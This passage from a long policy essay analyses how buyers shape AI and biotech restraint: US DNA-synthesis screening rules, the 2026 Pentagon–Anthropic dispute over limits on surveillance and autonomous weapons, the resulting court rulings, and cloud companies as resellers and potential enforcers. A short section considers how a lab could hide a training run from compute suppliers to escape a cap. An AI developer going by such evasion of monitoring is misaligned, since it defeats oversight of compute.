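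The US government tried to change this through its research funding. On April 29, 2024, the White House OSTP (2024), President Biden's science policy office, released a framework for screening. Researchers who received federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines for making it, only from providers that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Under the timetable in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, providers were to screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, from April 26, 2025, and sequences of at least 50 from October 2026.

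This gave the government considerable buyer power, even though laboratories place the orders themselves. Roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funding, according to estimates in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Mehta and Hopkins put the US share of worldwide purchases at 30 to 40 percent. If federally funded customers spend as much on average as the others, the funding rule covers about a quarter of the world market. In the three-lab example, a friendly buyer of that size lowers the critical discount factor from 0.67 to 0.53. (The true share may be smaller, because pharmaceutical companies are also major customers.)

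On May 5, 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, President Trump ordered the science policy office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The order called for stronger enforcement and for extending screening to research without federal funding. The replacement came out 15 months late, on November 5, 2026. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that, before the replacement came out, leaders of American DNA manufacturers joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in calling for a law to make screening compulsory.

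NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the new policy. Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, who have to:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified;
- verify their customers;
- report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

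Laboratory machines that print DNA must not run any job that verified software hasn't authorized, except for some limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The 2024 framework relied largely on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. Government tests of suppliers and their software help a friendly buyer recognize a defector. But the agency needs funding to do its work, and a later administration could revise the policy again.

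The rule does not cover privately funded laboratories and companies. NTI notes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Foreign suppliers that want American business have more reason to do so. Mehta and Hopkins report that large Chinese firms such as BGI have joined the consortium and say they follow its standards. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's DNA providers at about 34 percent and warns that a single lax supplier can become a loophole.

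A restriction may therefore last for years without stopping the customers it targets. If four in five providers screen orders, and nine in ten of those recognize a dangerous one, a customer who picks a provider at random has a 28 percent chance of getting a dangerous order filled. The chance rises to about 63 percent for a customer who tries three different providers, if none of them warns the others or the police. Prompt reporting of suspicious orders should reduce that chance, which is one reason the new policy requires it.

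Length limits leave another gap. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), who work for a foundation that funds biosecurity, write that gene-length screening is no longer enough on its own because new methods can assemble genomes from short pieces. They welcome the policy but accept that screening could become less reliable as technology changes.

### What the buyers explain

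| | Project Maven | Facial recognition | Smith & Wesson | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What sellers withheld** | AI analysis of drone footage | Facial recognition for US police | Handguns without added safety features and sales controls | Dangerous sequences, and sales to suspicious customers |
| **Sellers that joined** | One | Three, on different terms | One | Five in 2009, later most large providers |
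| **Other suppliers** | Anduril, Palantir, Microsoft, Amazon | Clearview AI, NEC and others | Rival gunmakers | Firms that don't screen |
| **What the state wanted** | The product | Mostly the product, though some cities banned it | Restraint, until the government changed | Restraint |
| **How long restraint lasted** | Weapons pledge from 2018 to 2025 | Amazon's suspension still in force in 2024 | About a year | Since 2009, and continuing |

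Sincerity does not explain these differences well. Google's employees had strong convictions, but the company eventually dropped its pledge. The DNA makers were concerned about misuse and also wanted to shape regulation, and their arrangement has lasted the longest. Smith & Wesson signed under threat of lawsuits and may never have been enthusiastic, but even a sincere company would have struggled to survive the boycott.

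The availability of other suppliers better explains whether the buyer went without than whether the seller gave in. The Pentagon and the police could get what they wanted from other companies. But Amazon kept its suspension, and most large DNA makers kept screening even though competitors did not. Competition hurt Smith & Wesson more because its customers cared about the restriction and could buy a similar gun elsewhere.

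The state's wishes matter too, but a friendly state wasn't enough for Smith & Wesson. The DNA makers were better placed because hardly any of their customers want a dangerous sequence. Screening costs them money and causes some delay, but they can still sell to almost everybody. How much business a seller loses by refusing seems to fit the four cases better than its motives or the number of other suppliers. That loss depends on what all its buyers want, weighted by how much they spend.

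Four cases can't establish this as a general rule. They come from different industries, and several possible causes changed together. Google's pledge ended after its employees had lost influence and its competitors had moved closer to the military, so the Pentagon's demand wasn't the only change. None of the cases involved several sellers jointly refusing a large, determined state buyer for long, so none directly tests such an agreement among AI labs.

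## The Pentagon, Anthropic and the rivals that took its place

When Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon had other suppliers ready. It was less prepared in early 2026, when it disagreed with Anthropic over two limits on the use of the company's model, Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the largely undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

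### A contract with two exceptions

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI won agreements with the same ceiling that summer, so the award was formally split among four companies. But according to National Law Review, Anthropic was the first frontier lab to deploy its models on classified government networks. A contract with a rival was of little use for classified work until the rival's model was available on those networks too.

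Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than ordinary customers. The Pentagon could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human deciding to attack. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon could therefore have accepted the two limits and ignored them, with little risk that Anthropic would find out. Its open opposition suggests that officials either expected to comply with whatever they signed or objected to a supplier setting any limits.

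In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic remove every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not written existing law with AI surveillance in mind. For example, an agency may lawfully buy some records about Americans that it would need a warrant to demand, and a contract for all lawful uses would let it use AI to combine them into profiles of millions of people. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

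On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. (The Trump administration calls his department the Department of War.) The order was the kind of countermove that Schelling had described, since any concession to Anthropic would now be an exception to a published rule. Anthropic maintained that dropping the two limits would undermine the purpose it was founded for. It had become harder to reach a compromise that both sides might have preferred to a break.

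### The deadline of February 27

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, and designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

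Judge Lin pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. But as bargaining tactics, both were meant to make refusal cost Anthropic more than the contract was worth. Anthropic later estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the threatened loss was at least 20 times the contract's maximum of $100 million a year.

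A penalty of this size also matters to the other labs. Suppose a lab values a restriction at 5, and would lose 1 if the Pentagon canceled its contract and another 20 if the Pentagon blacklisted it. If the lab risks only the contract, it keeps the restriction. If it thinks the chance of blacklisting is more than one in five, it drops the restriction. Judge Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and she observed that a public example works by deterring others.

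Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

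Hegseth's order to contractors was a secondary boycott, in which a buyer presses a seller's other customers to stop buying too. In the three-lab example, a hostile buyer with 1 percent of demand barely raises the critical discount factor, from 0.667 to 0.672. If it can force companies with another 24 percent to join, the boycott covers a quarter of demand and the critical discount factor rises to 0.79. The shares are hypothetical, but they show why the Pentagon's own spending is a poor guide to its power over a lab.

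Customers reacted before any court had ruled on whether Hegseth had this authority. More than 100 companies contacted Anthropic about the risks of doing business with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration.

The formal paperwork came afterwards. On March 2, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote a four-page memo to justify the designation. Hegseth signed the determination the next day, and Anthropic received notice of it on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and told him, "I think we are very close here." Judge Lin found this hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was a saboteur. The email is more consistent with the Pentagon wanting the product and using the designation to get better terms.

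### OpenAI's deal and the labs' common ground

Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. It allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes but said it had the same red lines as Anthropic. OpenAI planned to protect them by citing existing law and Pentagon policy in the contract, running its models only in the cloud behind safety software it controlled, and keeping its security-cleared staff involved. After heavy criticism, Altman admitted the company had rushed, and the two sides added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

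In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". The two companies' arrangements differed mainly in who decides when the law is silent or changes. Under Anthropic's terms, a new law allowing wider surveillance would not change what the Pentagon could do with Claude. Under a contract that refers to existing law, the effect would depend on how the contract incorporates that law and who interprets it. However, OpenAI's safety software gave it some practical control, and Anthropic had no comparable software that could intervene on the Pentagon's version of Claude. It isn't obvious which arrangement would have prevented more misuse.

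Altman had told staff before the deadline that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, which raises the question of whether OpenAI broke a shared restraint. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to stand together. Their argument, which follows the reasoning of the stag hunt, was that the Pentagon was trying to divide the labs by making each fear that another would give in, and that this could work only if no lab knew where the others stood.

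The labs' preferences about surveillance and autonomous weapons overlapped, but they had made no promises to one another. OpenAI believed that it could satisfy its own preferences while taking the contract. Hegseth's remark suggests that his other vendors had not even raised the issue with him, although he had a reason to exaggerate. xAI had accepted all lawful uses for classified work a few days before the deadline, so even a firm alliance of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would have left the Pentagon with a supplier. Google had already dropped its pledge on AI weapons and would later accept similar terms.

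Altman also asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every lab. If Anthropic had accepted them, the industry would have had a common standard, but one negotiated by OpenAI, which signed first, rather than by Anthropic, which had the strictest limits.

AI employees remained more united than the companies they worked for. On March 13, workers at OpenAI and Google, signing in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Google's staff had forced the company out of Maven in 2018, but this time neither company's staff prevented a deal with the Pentagon.

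The Pentagon's method also differed from a divide-and-conquer offer because it threatened the last company to refuse rather than rewarding the first to sign. There is no evidence that OpenAI received a bonus for signing first. A threat costs the buyer less than a bonus if it works, because the buyer never has to carry it out. The threat failed with Anthropic, and the Pentagon then had to start replacing a model that its own secretary had praised.

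The six-month phase-out reduced the disruption to the Pentagon, which could keep using Claude while its replacements arrived. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. Anthropic could have made the break more disruptive by ending the service at once, but that would have confirmed the government's fear that a supplier would switch off its product in wartime.

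### Eight suppliers in place of one

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with other companies for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks. Most reports listed seven companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection AI. Oracle was the eighth. Officials said they wanted to avoid depending on a single vendor.

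The Pentagon's classified work was now split among suppliers in practice, whereas before it had been split mainly on paper. The Pentagon can therefore quickly replace any supplier that objects to how its model is used. Splitting the work can also help protect restraint, but only for restrictions that at least one supplier has kept.

Reflection AI is a young American company that develops open-weight models. Its inclusion resembles a buyer's sponsorship of a new supplier, though it is milder than the second sourcing Anton and Yao describe. An agreement to use Reflection's models gives the company an important customer and experience of classified work, which could help it win other business. The agreement does not necessarily pay for the models' development.

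An open-weight supplier also has less opportunity to impose limits later. Once the Pentagon has a copy of the model, it can run and modify that copy without the supplier's help, and the supplier can only withhold the next version. But the court record suggests that Claude differed less from an open-weight model in this respect than officials had claimed, because Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model it had delivered to the Pentagon. The main attraction of open weights for a buyer may therefore be the freedom to retrain the model and remove any limits its developer trained into it.

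### Why the government objected to the limits

Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to dictate to the military. Apart from the insults, their argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but the public has no such control over a company's board. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, maintains that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the people. If every supplier could attach conditions, military policy might depend on which company had built the best model that year. People who share Anthropic's concerns might be less willing to let a supplier set conditions they disliked.

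Amodei accepted much of this, saying in his February 26 statement that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The remaining dispute was over whether refusing to supply a product for a particular purpose amounts to making such a decision. It doesn't if the military can easily buy the product elsewhere. But when only one suitable model is on the classified network, a refusal comes closer to the "veto power" that Hegseth complained about, at least until a replacement is ready.

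The government also had an operational objection. Michael wrote in his memo that the Pentagon would have to run a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. In a later declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it would worry any commander who might need an exception during an operation.

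Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. It is unclear from the record what the executive meant.

In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests malice or negligence. But the incident supports AFPI's point that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or set conditions on its technology can create a risk "even without an intent to sabotage".

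Michael added a simpler commercial argument on CNBC on November 20, Freedom Bunker reports. He said that companies in the Pentagon's supply chain develop weapons, so a model they can't use for that work is a risk to the supply chain. This complaint covers more than the two exceptions Anthropic had defended in the contract talks. Contractors may still have this problem if they use the commercial version, which has more restrictions than the Pentagon's version did. That is a good reason for weapons makers to buy a different model, but a weaker reason to bar Anthropic's model from work that its restrictions don't affect.

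### Cancellation or blacklisting

Anthropic replied that it had never objected to particular military operations and that AI could not handle some uses safely and reliably. It also submitted technical evidence that a deployed Claude model does not change, that Anthropic can't reach it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government offered nothing to rebut this. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment. It still worried that Anthropic might hide something in a future version, but Judge Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models.

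Many of Anthropic's defenders accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, and her injunction let it change suppliers by lawful means. Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* contrasts the government's conduct with winding down the relationship. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation argued in a brief that the government had imposed unconstitutional conditions outside the relevant contracts and threatened the free market (TPAF, 2026). Several trade associations of government contractors told the California court that their members feared similar treatment.

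The distinction matters to labs because it determines how much they could lose by refusing. If a buyer can only cancel, a lab that refuses loses that buyer's business and knows roughly how much that is worth. If the buyer can also punish the lab's dealings with others, the loss can be many times larger, and the lab can't predict it. A lab that would readily give up one contract to keep a restriction may drop the restriction when it faces that uncertainty.

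### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each in a different court. According to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*, Judge Lin considered the designation under a narrow defense procurement law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider orders. The challenge to the other designation, which was made under a law that applies across federal procurement, went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

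| | Defense procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal supply chain law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Conduct covered** | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious changes, data extraction or other manipulation |
| **Bad motive required** | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| **Ruling** | For Anthropic, August 27 | Against Anthropic, 2–1, September 25 |
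| **Cause of the designation** | Largely Anthropic's public criticism | The contract dispute |

Judge Lin suspended the measures before her in March and ruled against them in August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded its authority under the statute. The statute lets the secretary exclude a supplier from certain sensitive systems, but not make every defense contractor stop working with that supplier.

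The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, declining on April 8 to suspend the other designation while it considered the case (D.C. Circuit, 2026). Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed the risk of financial harm to one company against that of judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. At the oral argument in May, Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), which would be true of a model from any lab.

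The majority's September ruling depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Katsas found that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that its reasons for doing so are irrelevant. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". The majority also accepted that the Pentagon needed a clean break instead of a slow review of each system that used Claude. In its view, an ordinary cancellation for the same security reasons would have damaged Anthropic's reputation just as much.

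Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive conduct, like the words around it in the statute. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing restrictions the government disliked. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. By the same reasoning, the Pentagon could designate OpenAI because it controls the safety software around its models.

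The ruling may also discourage labs from making a restriction credible by training it into the model, because the majority treated training as manipulation. A lab that wants government business might therefore put its restrictions only in the contract, where it can waive them without telling anyone.

The two courts also disagreed about what had provoked the government. Judge Lin pointed out that Anthropic had kept its limits for two years without trouble, and that the government threatened a designation only after the dispute became public. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and that the break came when he refused the contract term. If Judge Lin is right, other labs may learn to refuse quietly, and rivals who don't know about a refusal can't be encouraged by it. If the appeals court is right, refusing quietly won't protect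 a lab.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the three judges or the full court to rehear the case. It complained that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

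On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive. The court had not ruled on the request by early December.

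### Where the government's buyer power ran out

The designation that survived is much narrower than what Hegseth announced in February. It covers work for the Pentagon, and the Associated Press notes that it does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government. A contractor must not use Claude "as part of the performance of" a covered contract, but it is unclear whether that includes using it in accounting software that serves the whole company. National Law Review predicts that some contractors will avoid the question by dropping Anthropic altogether, so the designation may affect more work in practice than the law requires.

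Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's models. In April, the company announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Judge Lin cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it, and that White House officials were discussing working with the company. Hegseth had been able to threaten Anthropic by pointing to other vendors, but the government evidently saw no equally good substitute for Mythos.

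The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, also tried to extend the Pentagon's demand. It had removed Anthropic's models from its AI platform on the day of Trump's order. In March, it published a draft contract clause that would have let the government use AI systems for any lawful government purpose. It backed away from that position in a June revision.

The General Services Administration deals with many suppliers whose main customers are private. If it asks for more than they will accept, some can decline, leaving agencies with fewer products. A civilian agency also can't easily argue, as the Pentagon did, that it needs unrestricted use because lives depend on it in wartime. That probably made the clause harder to defend than Hegseth's rule for military contracts, though the retreat alone doesn't show which objection mattered most.

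### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic forecast that it would lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue and that the full measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent. In April, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the company faced real harm and, according to Mondaq, that it could not recover such losses from the government even if it eventually won. A punishment can therefore deter a lab even if a court later finds it unlawful.

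Investors bought despite the forecast. By September, Anthropic's reported valuation had passed $900 billion, which the D.C. Circuit cited as a reason to doubt the damage to the company's reputation. Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share. The stock closed its first day at $97.17, up 17 percent, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Reports of the company's total value at that point range from about $1.3 trillion to almost $2 trillion.

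The price had fallen below $90 by the next morning, when Michael repeated on television that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. The shares were already falling when he spoke, so the drop doesn't show how much his remarks affected the price.

Anthropic prospered even though the ban on Pentagon work stayed in force throughout, so its growth is good evidence about the effect of that narrow ban. It is poor evidence about the wider orders to all agencies and all military contractors, which operated for only about five weeks before Judge Lin's injunction took effect on April 2. Lin made the same point when the government cited Anthropic's success, and she gave little weight to financial results from after the injunction. Nobody knows how much faster the company would have grown without the dispute.

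Other labs might find it harder to refuse as Anthropic did. Anthropic had a large private business, investors willing to wait and a product that many customers wanted. A lab that depended on military contracts, or needed to raise money during those five weeks, could have collapsed before a judge ruled. At least one of the Pentagon's newest AI suppliers, Reflection AI, has far less private business than Anthropic.

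## Cloud companies as buyers, resellers and shareholders

Anthropic's private business sustained it during its dispute with the Pentagon, but almost half of its revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also work for the Pentagon. Customers can buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts with these companies. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, which cites Anthropic's stock market filing of October 26.

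The same three companies rent Anthropic computing power, invest in it and build competing models.

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing power Anthropic must pay for** | $110 billion through 2036 | $114.5 billion through 2033 | $44.9 billion |
| **Investment in Anthropic** | About $18 billion, and up to $15 billion more | About $23 billion, and up to $20 billion more | Up to $5 billion, announced in 2025 |
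| **Share of Anthropic** | About 9 percent | At least 6.6 percent | – |
| **Own models** | Nova | Gemini | MAI |

Anthropic owes the three minimum payments, about $269 billion in all, whether or not it uses the computers. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, put its contracts with all suppliers at up to $807 billion, though it can cancel some of those contracts.

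OpenAI's closest tie is with Microsoft, which held about 27 percent of the company after its reorganization in October 2025. OpenAI agreed at the time to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures are hard to compare because the two companies record cloud sales differently. When a customer spends a dollar through a cloud, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its cut of about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic's fees to the clouds and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. If all of that went to the three clouds, their share of Anthropic's revenue after fees would be about 38 percent instead of 48.

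### Selling every lab's models

Amazon earns money whether a customer uses Claude or another model on its Bedrock platform. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight AI models to keep competing. "Customers always want choice," he said in a talk covered in Harvard Gazette's *Dumbest question is the one you never ask, says Amazon CEO* (2026), adding that most sophisticated applications already use several models. If one lab refuses a particular use, the customer can move that work to another lab's model on the same account. Amazon can therefore weaken the restriction by offering other models, without objecting to it.

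Easy switching has a more mixed effect on pace restraint. If it lets a defector in the three-lab example earn 85 in the first period instead of 70, the critical discount factor rises from 0.67 to 55/75, or 0.73. But it also lets rivals win those customers back as soon as they respond. With four-period contracts, the critical discount factor was 0.90. A pay-as-you-go cloud marketplace may therefore weaken pace restraint less than one long government contract.

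Cloud companies could also support restraint by refusing to sell models from labs that break it. If resellers with 48 percent of sales did this, and their customers didn't buy elsewhere, a defector's profit would fall from 70 to about 36 and the threshold would fall to 0.24. But all three cloud companies would have to take part, because if only Amazon dropped a model, its customers could buy it from Microsoft, Google or the lab itself.

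A cloud company with its own models has a reason to undermine restraint by the developers whose models it resells. In the filing, Anthropic warns that its partners can see its prices and commercial terms and could favor their own models. If Claude refuses a request, a cloud company can offer an in-house model that accepts it and keep all the revenue. Google is the most important case because it runs a frontier lab. If other developers made an agreement without Google, they would be competing with a supplier that already had their customers on its platform.

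### Seeing a training run and stopping it

A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, so the cloud company that operates them would probably notice it. The company would find it harder to tell what the lab was training, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that the company would miss progress that didn't depend on more computing power. But it could help enforce a cap on the size of runs, because it can also cut off the lab's access to the chips. Anthropic says that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming".

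Amazon could afford to lose Anthropic. Spread evenly, Anthropic's minimum payments come to about $11 billion a year. That is about 6 percent of the annualized sales of Amazon's cloud business, which are about $184 billion according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Earnings Miss Wall Street Targets*.

Amazon alone couldn't enforce a pause. Besides its contracts with the three clouds, Anthropic has $161.2 billion of equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom and has agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Amazon accounts for only a fifth of these commitments. A lab that wanted to hide a training run could use the supplier least likely to report it. Suppliers could pool their information, but one of them might itself be breaking the agreement, as in Stigler's cartels. Google and SpaceXAI both train frontier models in their own data centers, so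 no outside supplier would notice if either broke an agreement.

Contracts with minimum payments remove much of the reason for a company that sells computing power to oppose a pause. Amazon gets its minimum from Anthropic even if the computers stand idle, so a pause of a few months would cost it little. A pause of several years would put the next contract at risk, and perhaps Anthropic's ability to pay for the current one.

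A payment the lab owes in any case reduces *C*, *D* and *N* equally, so it drops out of the formula for the critical discount factor. The contract still matters because a lab that trains less no longer saves money on computing. If those savings were worth 10 a period, losing them would lower *C* from 30 to 20 and raise the threshold from 0.67 to 0.83. The loss is smaller if the lab can use the spare chips to serve customers, which should be easy while computing power is scarce.

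According to Muppidi and Hirsch, Anthropic could quickly draw on roughly $132 billion at the end of June. That would cover about four years of minimum payments to the three clouds, but those payments are only a third of its possible commitments. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that the company's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend. Anthropic can easily afford a pause of a few weeks, but one that held back its growth for years might bankrupt it.

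### Owning part of several labs

Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and is also among the backers of Anthropic that Fortune (2026) lists. A shareholder in both gains less when one takes business from the other. Suppose Lab A's managers give each dollar of Lab B's profit a weight *w*, where a dollar of A's own profit counts as 1. Assume too that B's profit falls from 30 to 10 as soon as A defects. Defection then gains A 40 but costs B 20, and the critical discount factor becomes

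(40 − 20w) / 60.

It is 0.67 if A ignores B's profit, 0.63 if *w* is 0.1, and 0.33 if A values B's profit as much as its own.

The weight is probably close to zero at Anthropic. Its seven founders together control 50.1 percent of the vote on key corporate matters, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Amazon's stake is limited to 12 percent and Google's to 14.99 percent, although each company can waive its own limit. These stakes are also too small to have much effect on how the clouds themselves compete. If Google takes business worth 10 in profit from Anthropic, Google loses only about 0.7 through its 6.6 percent stake.

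Economists disagree about whether shared ownership weakens competition, even in industries with much more data on it. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) estimated that it raised US air fares by 3 to 7 percent, but later researchers disputed the finding. Even if the effect is real, it may not be good for safety, because a shareholder in several labs wants whatever raises their combined profit, which could be higher prices rather than a slower race.

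### What competition authorities have found

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained shares, claims on revenue, and certain rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for labs to switch clouds and for other companies to get computing power and engineers, and could give the cloud companies sensitive information that others didn't have. The staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

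Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger review. In its view, Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but did not control it. In 2024, the authority had also closed inquiries into Anthropic's ties with Google and Amazon. It dropped the Amazon case because Anthropic's British business was too small for the merger rules to apply, without ruling on whether the partnership was harmful.

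The features that worried the American staff are the ones a cloud company would need to enforce restraint, although neither authority was studying that subject. A cloud company can detect a breach only if it has information about the lab, and its threat to cut the lab off works only if the lab can't easily leave. An authority that made switching easier would help competition but also weaken cloud companies as enforcers.

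The ties have grown much closer since these reviews. Amazon's first agreement with Anthropic, in 2023, was to invest up to $4 billion. Anthropic tells investors that its relationships with cloud companies have attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more.

### The clouds after the Pentagon's designation

When Hegseth announced in February that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic, his order appeared to cover all three cloud companies. Suppose they had obeyed and their customers hadn't bought Claude elsewhere. In the three-lab example, a boycott covering 48 percent of demand raises the critical discount factor from 0.67 to 0.91. Anthropic would also have lost much of its computing power. The Pentagon's own orders were a tiny part of Anthropic's business, so the government could have done it the most damage through the cloud companies.

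The cloud companies kept selling Claude. Sales through them made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so even if all the first-quarter revenue had come through the clouds, it would have made up only 29 percent of the half-year total. Large cloud sales must therefore have continued after the designation. Amazon also signed a major new computing agreement with Anthropic in April, about a month after the formal designation.

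The cloud companies had good commercial reasons to keep selling Claude, since dropping it would have cost them fees, computing revenue and probably part of their investment in Anthropic. They may also have doubted that Hegseth's order was lawful, and they didn't have to obey it once Judge Lin's injunction took effect in April. Their decision to keep selling helped Anthropic survive after it refused the Pentagon's terms, but it doesn't show that they agreed with Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons.

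### How Fable 5 went offline

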